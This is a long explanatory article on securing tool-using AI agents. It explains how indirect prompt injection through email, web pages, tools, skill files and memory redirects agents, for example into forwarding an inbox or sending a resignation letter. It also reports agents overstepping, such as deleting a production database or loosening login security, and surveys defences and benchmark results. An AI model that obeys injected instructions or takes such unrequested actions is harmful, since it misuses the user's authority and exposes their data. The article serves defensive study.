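# Security of tool-using AI agents: privileged actions and access to sensitive data

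## How an AI agent turns a request into an action

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. A plain chatbot only produces text, but an agent can also search a mailbox, edit a file, pay an invoice or run a program. It takes instructions in ordinary language and acts with the permissions of the person or company it serves. Companies sell agents that help with mail and calendars, write code inside a repository, and fill in forms in a browser.

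Tool-using agents pose a security problem because they read a lot of text that their users did not write, such as incoming mail and web pages, while holding permissions that the writers of that text lack. If a stranger's text can steer an agent, the stranger can in effect use the agent's permissions. Developers and security researchers mostly agree on this description but disagree about the remedy. Some focus on training the model to ignore such text, others on software outside the model that checks each action, or on giving the agent less access.

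A mail assistant is a small example that shows most of the difficulty. Suppose a user types "summarise today's mail and book a meeting with Priya about the budget". The assistant can read the inbox, the calendar and the contacts, and it can send mail. This is an ordinary request. OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*, a guide to ChatGPT, describes nearly the same task, in which the user connects Gmail and Google Calendar, then has ChatGPT find an email, check the calendar and prepare a meeting.

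### The loop

The model receives the user's request together with other text. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies this context (the text the model works from at that moment), executes the model's tool calls and returns the results. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. Its harness builds a list of items, each with a role that sets how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The harness first adds general instructions, then definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, a description of the computer it is working on, and finally the user's message.

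The harness sends all of this to the model. Software converts the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for fragments of text, and the model produces new tokens that continue the sequence. The output is either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It receives each tool's description and results, but never the tool's code. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the context and sends the full context through the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that happens.

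For the mail assistant, a run might look like this:

| Tool call from the model | What the harness does | What joins the context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for mail received today | Queries the mail service with the user's credentials | A list of senders and subjects |
| Read those messages | Fetches each one | The full text of every message, whoever wrote it |
| Look up Priya | Queries the contacts | Priya's address |
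| List this week's events | Queries the calendar | The user's free and busy hours |
| Create an event | Writes to the calendar and invites Priya | A confirmation |
| None | Shows the final message to the user | The summary and a note about the meeting |

The assistant never uses its ability to send mail here. The ability is present all the same, in every round.

The call that books the meeting could take the following form under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data:

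```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 5,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_event",
    "arguments": {
      "title": "Budget meeting",
      "start": "2026-12-08T14:00",
      "attendees": ["priya@example.com"]
    }
  }
}
```

A real message also carries metadata, such as the protocol version and the name of the sending application. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires the server that receives the call to validate its inputs. The server therefore returns an error for a date in the past, and the harness should pass that error to the model so that it can correct the call and retry. A call with a valid date but the wrong guest passes validation because its form is correct.

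The format has no standard field to record which sentence in the context led to the call, and this omission matters more for security than what the format includes. The user's request and a line in somebody's email could produce exactly the same message, and the calendar service could not tell which one had led to it.

### Where the agent's reach comes from

A tool call needs credentials so that the mail service can identify whose mailbox to open. The user normally grants access once, by signing in to the mail provider and approving a list of permissions that an application requests. The provider then issues an access token (unrelated to the text tokens above), which is a string that works like a key card. The software that executes the tool calls stores the access token and attaches it to each request. The token never has to appear in the model's input, which helps keep it from leaking but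 doesn't limit what a tool call can do with it.

Providers grant permission in fairly large units. Google divides access to Gmail into "scopes", mostly by kind of action: one scope for viewing messages and settings, one for sending, one for drafts and sending together, a broader one for reading, composing and sending, and one for everything including permanent deletion. A metadata scope covers labels and headers but not the body of the message. No scope is limited to a particular day or correspondent so, leaving aside add-ons that run inside Gmail, a user who wants the mail assistant to read the text of today's messages must also give it access to every older message.

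Products often request more than the narrowest scope. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, found that ChatGPT's Gmail connection uses the scope for reading, composing and sending mail. That scope excludes only immediate deletion that bypasses the trash. OpenAI's *Outlook email and calendar app for ChatGPT* lists permissions for Microsoft's mail service that include sending mail, changing mailbox settings, editing contacts and staying connected when the user is away. One reason for requesting broad access is that an assistant that summarises mail may later have to answer some of it. Another is that people dislike approving a new permission for each task.

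The user asked for a summary and one calendar entry, but the credentials allow the assistant to read years of correspondence and write to anyone in the user's name. A human secretary with the boss's password has the same excess access, but common sense and the fear of dismissal keep the secretary within the job. Unless someone has added other controls, only the model's interpretation of the request limits the agent to what the user asked for. The model can get this wrong even when no attacker is involved, for instance by inviting the wrong Priya.

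An agent can take an action only if the harness offers a tool for it and the agent's credentials permit it. To send mail, for example, the agent needs both a tool for sending and an access token that permits sending. Google runs MCP servers for its office products with tools that search mail, create drafts and schedule meetings. These servers "inherit the same permissions" as the user, so an agent can do no more through them than the user is allowed to do, but users have broad permissions over their own mailboxes.

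Some tools are so general that a list of an agent's tools gives little idea of what it can do. Coding agents usually have a shell, a tool that runs any command the operating system accepts. The agent can use it to reach every file and network address open to the account it runs under, including files where other programs have left passwords. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and addresses a program can reach, but it may not cover every tool. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself supplies, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

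Much of an agent's access to tools and services now goes through MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before that, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a service. Now a service can offer one MCP server, running on the user's machine or remotely, and any compatible application can connect to it. The application requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The harness places these in the context, and the model picks from them. The maintainers' release post for the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits. That count includes installations by automated systems, but it still indicates heavy use.

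The protocol has rules for authorisation and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it does not ensure that a server is trustworthy. Whoever runs the server writes the tool descriptions that the model reads, and the server can change its list of tools over time. The specification therefore requires applications to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

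Many agents save notes from one session and load them into the context of later ones, so information an agent reads in one session can affect what it does in another. OpenAI tells users that, if they have memory switched on, information from connected Google apps may help to personalise ChatGPT. Memory lets the mail assistant learn that budget meetings take an hour, but it can also keep a sentence from Monday's mail in the context on Thursday, when the original message is no longer there. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that an agent can carry a corrupted premise forward indefinitely in this way.

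### Instructions and data in one stream

After the mail assistant has read the inbox, its context is one sequence of tokens containing the instructions from the operator (the company that set the agent up), the user's request, the tool descriptions and the text of perhaps thirty emails. The harness labels the parts, but in Anthropic's interface the result of a tool call is returned in a message with the role of user, inside a block that identifies it as a tool result. A stranger's email therefore has the same role as the user's own request, and the block's label distinguishes the two.

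A label of this kind influences the model but doesn't guarantee how it will behave. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025. A language model doesn't process instructions and data separately; it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers train models to give more weight to some parts of the context than to others, but this creates only a tendency, perhaps a strong one, and doesn't enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

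The comparison in David C's title is to SQL injection, and it is the one most security engineers make first. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A website that looks up customers by surname might build its query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a line of SQL. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can then change what the query does, and perhaps read or alter the whole database. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites because the underlying flaw can be fixed.

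A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The program first sends the database a query with a placeholder for the surname. The database parses this query, which fixes what it will do, and only then inserts the surname. If the surname contains SQL, the database searches for it as a name and finds no match, rather than running it as a command.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the fixes for two other old weaknesses, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. In each case attackers had passed off data as commands, and engineers solved the problem by changing the structure of the system after attempts to recognise malicious input had failed. The paper lists the fix for language models as open. A parser can use SQL's grammar to decide which characters are commands before any data arrives,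 but English has no such grammar. "Please send the figures to Maria by Friday" is an instruction if the user types it and a fact to report if it appears in a message the assistant is summarising. A developer can put the emails in a marked slot, but the model still has to read them together with the request to do anything useful with them.

Unlike a surname in a database query, which never needs to change what the query does, an email often should change what an assistant does. If Priya has written that she can only manage Tuesday afternoon, the assistant ought to book Tuesday afternoon, and a user may reasonably ask it to deal with whatever the messages request. Completely separating instructions from data would make the assistant safe by preventing it from doing that job. The user wants some content to influence some actions in some respects, which is much harder to specify than an empty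 slot in a query.

Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and others in which current models kept no usable separation between instructions and data, and neither prompting nor further training reliably produced one. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. These are arguments against a guarantee, but they do not show how often a well-trained model will fail, and a model that fails very rarely could be good enough for some uses.

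### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, means instructions that make a model depart from what its operator or user wants. It is direct when the attacker types the instructions and indirect when they arrive in content the agent reads while it works, such as an email, a web page, a shared document or the output of a tool. That content is untrusted whenever someone other than the user or the operator may have written it.

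A user gains little from direct injection against the mail assistant, because they are already entitled to read and send their own mail. Direct injection matters when the agent has more access than the person talking to it, as with a customer service agent that can open every customer's records. For a personal assistant, indirect injection is the greater worry. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV. A recruiter's screening system reads the text and acts on it by approving the applicant for an interview. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, the agent has more tools, and an email from an unknown sender leads it to gather sensitive messages from the user's inbox and forward them. Security engineers call this exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it.

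Every component in the forwarding case works as designed. The mail service receives a valid access token and a well-formed request, and the harness executes the tool calls that the model emits. Direct and indirect prompt injection are also not always distinct, because a user can paste a stranger's text into their own message, which gives that text the user's authority.

Computer security has long called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its own authority. The original deputy was a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computing company Tymshare in about 1977. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it stored statistics on its use. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed the write because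 the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but nobody had broken into anything. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's, and had no way to specify which it was using.

The mail assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It can open the mailbox with the user's authority, and its context contains text written by a stranger who cannot.

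The compiler's designers could have fixed the problem by requiring the user to hand over the right to open the output file along with its name. A user without that right could then not point the compiler at the billing records. This works because the file name enters through one known slot, and the system can tie the user's authority to that slot. A language model's tool call has no such slot, because the model generates the call from its whole context and cannot reliably identify which part was decisive. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume that confusion will sometimes happen and to limit its consequences.

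David C relays a simple rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If applied strictly to the mail assistant, this rule would stop the forwarding attack, since a stranger has no right to read the user's inbox. It would also stop the assistant from booking the meeting once it had read the day's mail, because a stranger has no right to write to the user's calendar.

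## Threat models: who can misdirect an agent, and through what

A threat model describes the danger a system's designers are preparing for. It has four parts: what needs protecting, who might attack it, what the attacker controls, and what the designers assume they can trust. For the mail assistant, the things to protect are the user's correspondence and calendar, and the power to write to people in the user's name. The attacker might be a stranger who knows the user's address and controls only the text of the messages they send. The designers trust the user, the harness and the mail service.

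Any claim that a defence works depends on assumptions about who the attacker is and what they can control. A filter on incoming mail could work well against a stranger who sends malicious emails but do nothing to stop someone who has tampered with the calendar tool.

### The usual model in research

Much of the research on indirect prompt injection starts from roughly the same assumptions as *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing defences. *AutoDojo* treats the user, the model, the harness and any defence the operator has installed as trusted, and the content that tools return as untrusted. The attacker can write to at least one source that the agent will read during its task, such as a hotel review or an email, and can observe when an attempt succeeds. The attacker can't see inside the model or the harness and doesn't know which defence is running.

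This attacker wants the agent either to call a tool the user never asked for or to call the right tool with an argument the attacker chose. For example, the mail assistant might forward a message to a stranger, or it might add a stranger to the guest list of the budget meeting. The extra guest is probably harder to notice, since the user did ask for a meeting.

Ma and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know what any user will request, so one planted text has to work across many tasks. *ContextLure* (2026) instead assumes an attacker who can read the earlier, harmless conversation between user and agent. Such an attacker can present an unauthorised transfer as a continuation of something the user was already doing.

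Trusting the user is reasonable for a personal assistant but not for a company's customer service agent. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) treats the user as the attacker and the web service behind the agent as the target. Its benchmark contains 44 vulnerabilities in twelve web applications, and the agents tested offered only limited protection against users who tried to exploit those vulnerabilities.

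### Unwanted actions and leaked data

Security engineers usually sort harm into three kinds. Harm to integrity means that someone has made an unauthorized change, which for an agent usually means an unwanted action. Harm to confidentiality means that data has reached someone not entitled to it, and harm to availability means that a system or its data has become unusable. *Mind the Web* (2025) applies this scheme to agents that operate a browser. It classifies making the agent abandon its task as harm to availability, making it act inside the user's logged-in accounts as harm to integrity, and extracting the user's password for a social network as harm to both confidentiality and integrity.

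Unwanted actions and data leaks overlap, because an agent often leaks data by taking an action. For example, a stranger's email might make a mail assistant forward the inbox. The distinction still matters for choosing a defence. Removing the assistant's ability to send mail would block that route for the leak, but a hostile message could still make it delete next week's appointments. An agent that handles only public data has no secrets to leak, but it can still do damage if it has write permission.

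Researchers have studied unwanted actions far more than leaks. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 papers on attacks and found that 30 covered attacks on integrity, four on confidentiality and two on availability. These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, not how often each harm occurs. They also include attacks on systems that aren't agents, such as models that score academic papers. Wang and colleagues note that the confidentiality attacks increasingly work by hijacking the agent's actions, so a test suite built around hijacking may also cover some leaks.

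### The channels

Web pages are the most open channel, because anyone can publish one and many sites let visitors comment on pages they don't own. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes a range of exposed agents, from full browser agents to chatbots with web search and small custom programs that watch a page for changes. The risk from a hostile page depends on what else the agent can reach. In one demonstration in *Mind the Web*, a user asked a browser agent for a summary, and instructions embedded in the content led it to send a file from the user's computer to the attacker's website. Attacks that acted in the user's accounts needed a live login or stored credentials, so an agent browsing without either puts much less at risk.

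An attacker can choose whom to email, and the victim's private data is usually in the same inbox as the hostile message. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on risks to agents, describes a version of the forwarding attack in which the hostile email does nothing until the user asks for a summary of the thread. The user never has to click on anything. Attacks through shared documents work in a similar way. For both, the main risk is to confidentiality, though an assistant that also pays invoices or edits calendars puts those at risk too.

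Tools are a less obvious channel. In a tool supply-chain compromise, an attacker creates or alters a component that the agent relies on, such as an MCP server or a plugin. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and put text directly into the model's context. That text can arrive before the agent uses the tool, because the harness loads the tool's description at the start. The damage depends on what data the tool can access, what it can change and whether it can communicate externally. A user who avoids suspicious websites can still be exposed through a compromised connector installed months earlier.

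*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models against attacks through these channels. Without added defences, the models withstood an average of at least 92.78% of the attacks in three test sets that used web and local content. The averages were much lower for two sets of attacks through MCP tools, at 62.10% and 75.86%, and lowest for attacks through skill files, at 56.67%. A skill file is a package of written guidance and tool instructions that teaches an agent a new kind of task. The sets also differ in ways other than channel, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the channel alone. An attacker who adapts to a defence may do better than any of these figures suggest.

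Even so, the pattern has a plausible explanation. Developers can train a model to be suspicious of instructions in a web page, since pages seldom have a legitimate reason to give them. But skill files and tool descriptions exist to tell the agent what to do. Zhao and colleagues observe that a malicious addition to a skill file looks just like legitimate guidance unless someone compares it with the user's goal.

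In a memory poisoning attack, an outsider gets false facts or unauthorised instructions into the notes an agent keeps between sessions. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026) describes the attack's defining property as persistence, meaning that the harm can come during a later, innocent task, after the attacker has stopped doing anything. The agent's permissions may have changed by then, so an agent that could only read data when it saved the note might be able to send messages or make payments when it uses the note.

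Companies seeking to promote themselves can also misdirect an agent. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to promote themselves through assistants' memories. The links typically sat behind buttons offering an AI summary of a page, and they asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked, and their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. A successful attempt would bias the advice a user received weeks later, perhaps about health or investments. Giving that advice requires no unusual tool call, so controls on sending and paying would not catch it.

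Agents increasingly receive messages from other agents, such as when one agent divides a job among several helpers. A helper that reads a hostile web page may include its content in a report, which the receiving agent then trusts because it came from another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) demonstrates attacks that exploit this kind of trust when neither the user nor the developer has any bad intent. Credentials can also spread between agents. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an access token for managing code repositories leaks from a privileged agent to a less privileged one, and an outsider then gets the second agent to publish or delete a private repository. An operator who reviews each agent separately could therefore miss risks that arise from the agents' combined permissions.

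### When the user supplies the hostile text

The usual threat model works badly when a trusted user gives an agent text that a stranger wrote. People paste error logs into coding agents and upload contracts for summary without reading every line. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that instructions hidden in such material could produce biased summaries and false claims on popular platforms without the user's knowledge. The promotional links that Microsoft found have a similar effect, since clicking one fills in the prompt for the user.

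In all these cases the text reaches the model through the user's own message. The documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, lists pasted logs and code among untrusted content and warns that the content itself is a threat, "not just the sender". Threat models in research often leave this case out. Zhao and colleagues, for example, exclude attacks through the user's message. Their defence derives its rules from the user's stated objective before the agent calls any tool, which is sensible if the user wrote the objective. But if part of it came from a web forum, the rules could permit what the forum poster wanted, although the user has to confirm them and might notice.

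Treating all pasted text as data rather than instructions would sometimes be wrong, because a user who pastes installation steps into a coding agent may want the agent to follow them. The harness can record that the text came in the user's message, but it cannot reliably determine who wrote each sentence or how much authority the user meant to give it.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do serious harm when everybody involved means well. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang et al., 2026) defines an unintended behaviour as an unsafe departure from what the user wanted, arising from harmless instructions in a harmless environment. In its main example, a user asks an agent to create an account with limited privileges on a computer. The agent switches on password access for everyone on the machine, which makes the computer easier to break into.

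Jones and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary mistake. An agent that tries to save a file but clicks "Delete" has understood the request but made an error in carrying it out, which more capable models should do less often. The agent in the login example misread the request and then competently carried out the wrong plan. The researchers use the agent's written reasoning to tell the two apart, though they accept that it is an imperfect guide to how the model reached its decision.

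They trace such behaviour to two features of ordinary requests. In underspecification, the user leaves out a requirement or limit that seemed too obvious to mention. In delegation of control, the user gives the agent so much freedom that it makes unsafe decisions by itself. Neither is easy to remove, because nobody can list every constraint in advance, and trying to could take as much work as doing the task. OpenAI acknowledges this in its published rules for model behaviour, under which an agent should fill in missing details while controlling side effects in the real world.

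Jones and colleagues built a system that searches for such harm to find out how readily it occurs. A language model takes a harmless task from an existing benchmark, proposes a harm that could plausibly happen during the task, and slightly rewords the request to make that harm more likely. An agent then attempts the task, and the system revises the wording based on what happened, while checking that the request stays realistic and benign. From a set of 361 such starting points, the search led Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, to cause harm in up to 72.5% of those involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications.

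The system chose its wording to cause harm, so these rates do not estimate how often users encounter it. They do show that requests similar to ordinary ones can be misread in harmful ways, at least by that model. Some of the successful wordings also caused harm when the researchers tried them on other leading agents.

This problem belongs in a threat model even if it is also a matter of reliability. Limits on permissions help because they restrict what the agent can do whatever the reason for its error, although separating the user's instructions from a stranger's doesn't help when every instruction came from the user. A vague request such as "deal with my mail" can lead to mistakes, and it also makes attacks easier. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever the content called for than when the user specified the action.

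### Two lists of threats

Organisations that deploy agents tend to start from a published list of threats. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit-led security community, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025 with more than 100 contributors. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief names only three attack vectors: prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool supply-chain compromise. The table compares these with OWASP's ten categories, whose definitions are condensed from Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*.

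| OWASP category | Meaning | Treatment in the Frontier Model Forum's brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent goal hijack | Injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent | An attack vector, under prompt injection |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools harmfully, through manipulation or ambiguity | No separate category; appears as a result of injection or of a misread request |
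| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits inherited credentials or delegated trust | Identity management is an open research question |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with third-party tools, plugins or agents | An attack vector |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or starts code that does harm | Part of the danger from compromised tools |
| Memory and context poisoning | Someone corrupts stored context | An attack vector |
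| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Mentions trust between agents as a challenge |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents and systems | Mentions compounding errors and injections that spread |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | Someone uses people's trust in the agent to obtain approval or information | Warns that users may approve without looking |
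| Rogue agents | An agent drifts or falls under hostile control | Mentions misaligned actions and insider threats |

OWASP's list is broader, particularly where several agents work together or share credentials, but its categories overlap a good deal. For example, the forwarded inbox is a goal hijack carried out by misusing a legitimate tool, and arguably an abuse of the user's privileges too. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives a known incident for most of the categories, which helps a security team recognise them but doesn't show how common each one is.

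None of OWASP's ten categories is specifically for harm without an attacker, but several include it. Ambiguous instructions come under tool misuse. Sotiropoulos illustrates cascading failures with a security agent that mistakes normal traffic for an attack, and other agents then shut down parts of the network. His example of a rogue agent is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database with no outsider involved. The Forum's brief directly describes accidental harm from benign requests, but it focuses on attacks and says only that the same protections may help against accidental harm.

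The brief leaves out criminals who use agents to attack others, treating them as a separate subject. According to the brief, model developers have to work on resistance to injection and memory poisoning, while the companies that deploy agents can apply sandboxes, least privilege (giving a program only the access its present task needs) and monitoring. Users decide which accounts to connect, and the Forum notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant.

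## The case for training models to resist injected instructions

Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to recognise and disregard instructions from strangers. Both companies justify this training by what an agent is for. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, explains that an agent must browse websites and work with its user's data to be useful, and that every page it opens could carry an attack. Nobody can vet the open web or an inbox in advance, so on this view the mail assistant has to read whatever arrives and decide whose instructions to follow.

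OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. A few customers try social engineering, manipulating the worker by lying about a missing payment or making threats. Companies give their staff rules for handling this and still expect some of them to be fooled. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist such manipulation better than a person would, but adds that this will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

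### Ranking the sources of instructions

The basic technique is the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that determines which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with unrestricted access to the machine. They ranked the developer's system message first, the user's message second and tool outputs last.

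The model should follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the purpose of the higher-ranked ones, as when a customer asks a car sales bot to speak Spanish. To teach this, the researchers split up requests, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. Other lower-ranked instructions conflict with the higher-ranked ones or are unrelated to them. For most of these, the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them.

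Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web search result as unwanted. This rule is simple, but it would be too strict for the mail assistant, since Priya's request for Tuesday afternoon also arrives in a tool's output. They recognised that a model that never followed lower-ranked text would lose much of its usefulness. Even their milder training made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse or ignore some harmless requests.

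OpenAI's ranking now has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses that the instructions at level $i$ allow, counting down from the system message. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1}\cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

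Each level narrows the choice further, but the model ignores any level that would leave no options. Suppose the operator forbids the mail assistant to write to outside addresses, and an email asks it to forward the inbox to a stranger. No response satisfies both, so the assistant ignores the email's request. Without the operator's rule, the assistant could summarise the mail, book the meeting and also forward the inbox. There is then no formal conflict, and the formula, read literally, would allow the email's instruction. Wallace and colleagues used a broader test that also excludes instructions unrelated to the task. It excludes the email's request, but applying it takes judgement.

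Guo and colleagues wanted training tasks that a short program could grade, because a model graded by another model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In a typical task, a high-ranking message contains a rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and an attacker model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the model being trained break it. The attacker tests drafts on the current version of that model and revises them before submitting one. The set also includes tasks where refusing counts as failure, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing anything that looked suspicious.

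After this training, paid human attackers who could revise their attempts succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. They were attacking simple rules like the one about the PIN rather than an agent with tools. On OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections against agents, the model's score rose from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00. The model did modestly worse in ordinary conversation, where its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

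The hierarchy depends on the harness labelling text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training leads a model to give more influence to any text with a privileged label, which would include a stranger's text that the harness has mislabelled. Models also seem to follow the hierarchy less well at its lower end. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley and Kan (2026) found that models complied with it in 84.6% of conflicts between system and user but in only 69.6% of those between user and tool output, the kind that matters for indirect injection. Several models were better at refusing unauthorised tool calls than at ignoring planted text meant to change the language or facts of their answers.

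### Simulated attacks, marks and classifiers

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude when it identifies the instructions and declines to follow them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a separate model that the company trained to find attacks on the agent in Atlas, its web browser. The attacking model can first test an attack in a simulator and read the target's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox contained injected instructions. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks found this way and released it to all Atlas users.

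Marking untrusted text is a simpler aid. The harness can wrap an email or web page in delimiters or, as the Frontier Model Forum describes, transform the text so that its origin is obvious to the model. Marking works only if the model has learned, from its training or its prompt, to treat marked text as data rather than instructions.

A classifier is a model that scores text or actions as likely hostile or harmless. It can examine an agent's input, its output, or its activations, which are the numbers the agent's model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters its browser agent's context. In some of its products, a second classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. OpenAI reports that filters on input alone usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often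 without the necessary context.

In the mail assistant's loop, training happens before the assistant runs and affects each tool call the model chooses. Marking happens when the harness adds the fetched messages to the context, and an input classifier reads them at about the same point. A classifier on activations runs while the model processes the messages. An output classifier checks the model's tool call before the harness can execute it. Unlike a fixed rule, which could be applied at the same point, the classifier only estimates how likely an action is to be harmful, and it can be wrong.

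### The fall in attack success

The best evidence for training comes from successive Claude models. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that the breach rate against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt when the model ran without added safeguards. By July, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a model) reported that attacks succeeded in one scenario in 14 in a similar test. On a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with several partners, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In Anthropic's browser test, the success rate per attempt without safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.7%. With classifiers on incoming content and outgoing actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

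Attack success rates have not fallen with every new model. In the same browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Opus 4.8, while Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, at 0.93%.

### Whether a model can separate instructions from data

Low attack rates don't answer David C's structural objection that a language model enforces no boundary between instructions and data. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, found a way to measure the problem. They treat a model $g$ as taking two inputs, a task $s$ and some data $d$. They then add an unrelated request $x$, called a probe, to the data in one run and to the task in another, and compare the results:

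$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ measures how much the two output distributions differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that simply joined its two inputs would behave identically in both runs and score zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the researchers used probes with a one-word answer. In one example, the task is to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and a probe inside the passage asks for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the passage. Among the probes that a model answers when they are in the task, the practical score is the share it leaves unanswered when they are in the data.

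Nine models available by 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Careful prompting raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, which still left hundreds of failures in a set of 9,160 examples. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, raised the seven open models' average score to about 95%. But it also made them worse at following instructions they were supposed to follow. The share of probes they answered when the probe was placed in the task fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

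These models are old, and the probes were harmless questions that a helpful assistant might reasonably answer, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model would obey an injected instruction to forward a user's inbox. Zverev and colleagues also accept that experiments can't prove that separating instructions from data is impossible.

Some of the same researchers later tried to build a boundary between instructions and data into the model. An ordinary model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the word "forward" gets the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) rotates the embedding of every token that arrives as data by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The model can then distinguish data from instructions starting at its first layer.

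The separation score rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injected texts, but only from 45% to 36% on another. An attacker can't forge the rotation by typing fake delimiters, because the surrounding software decides which tokens count as data. The model still has to learn how to use this distinction, and it does so imperfectly.

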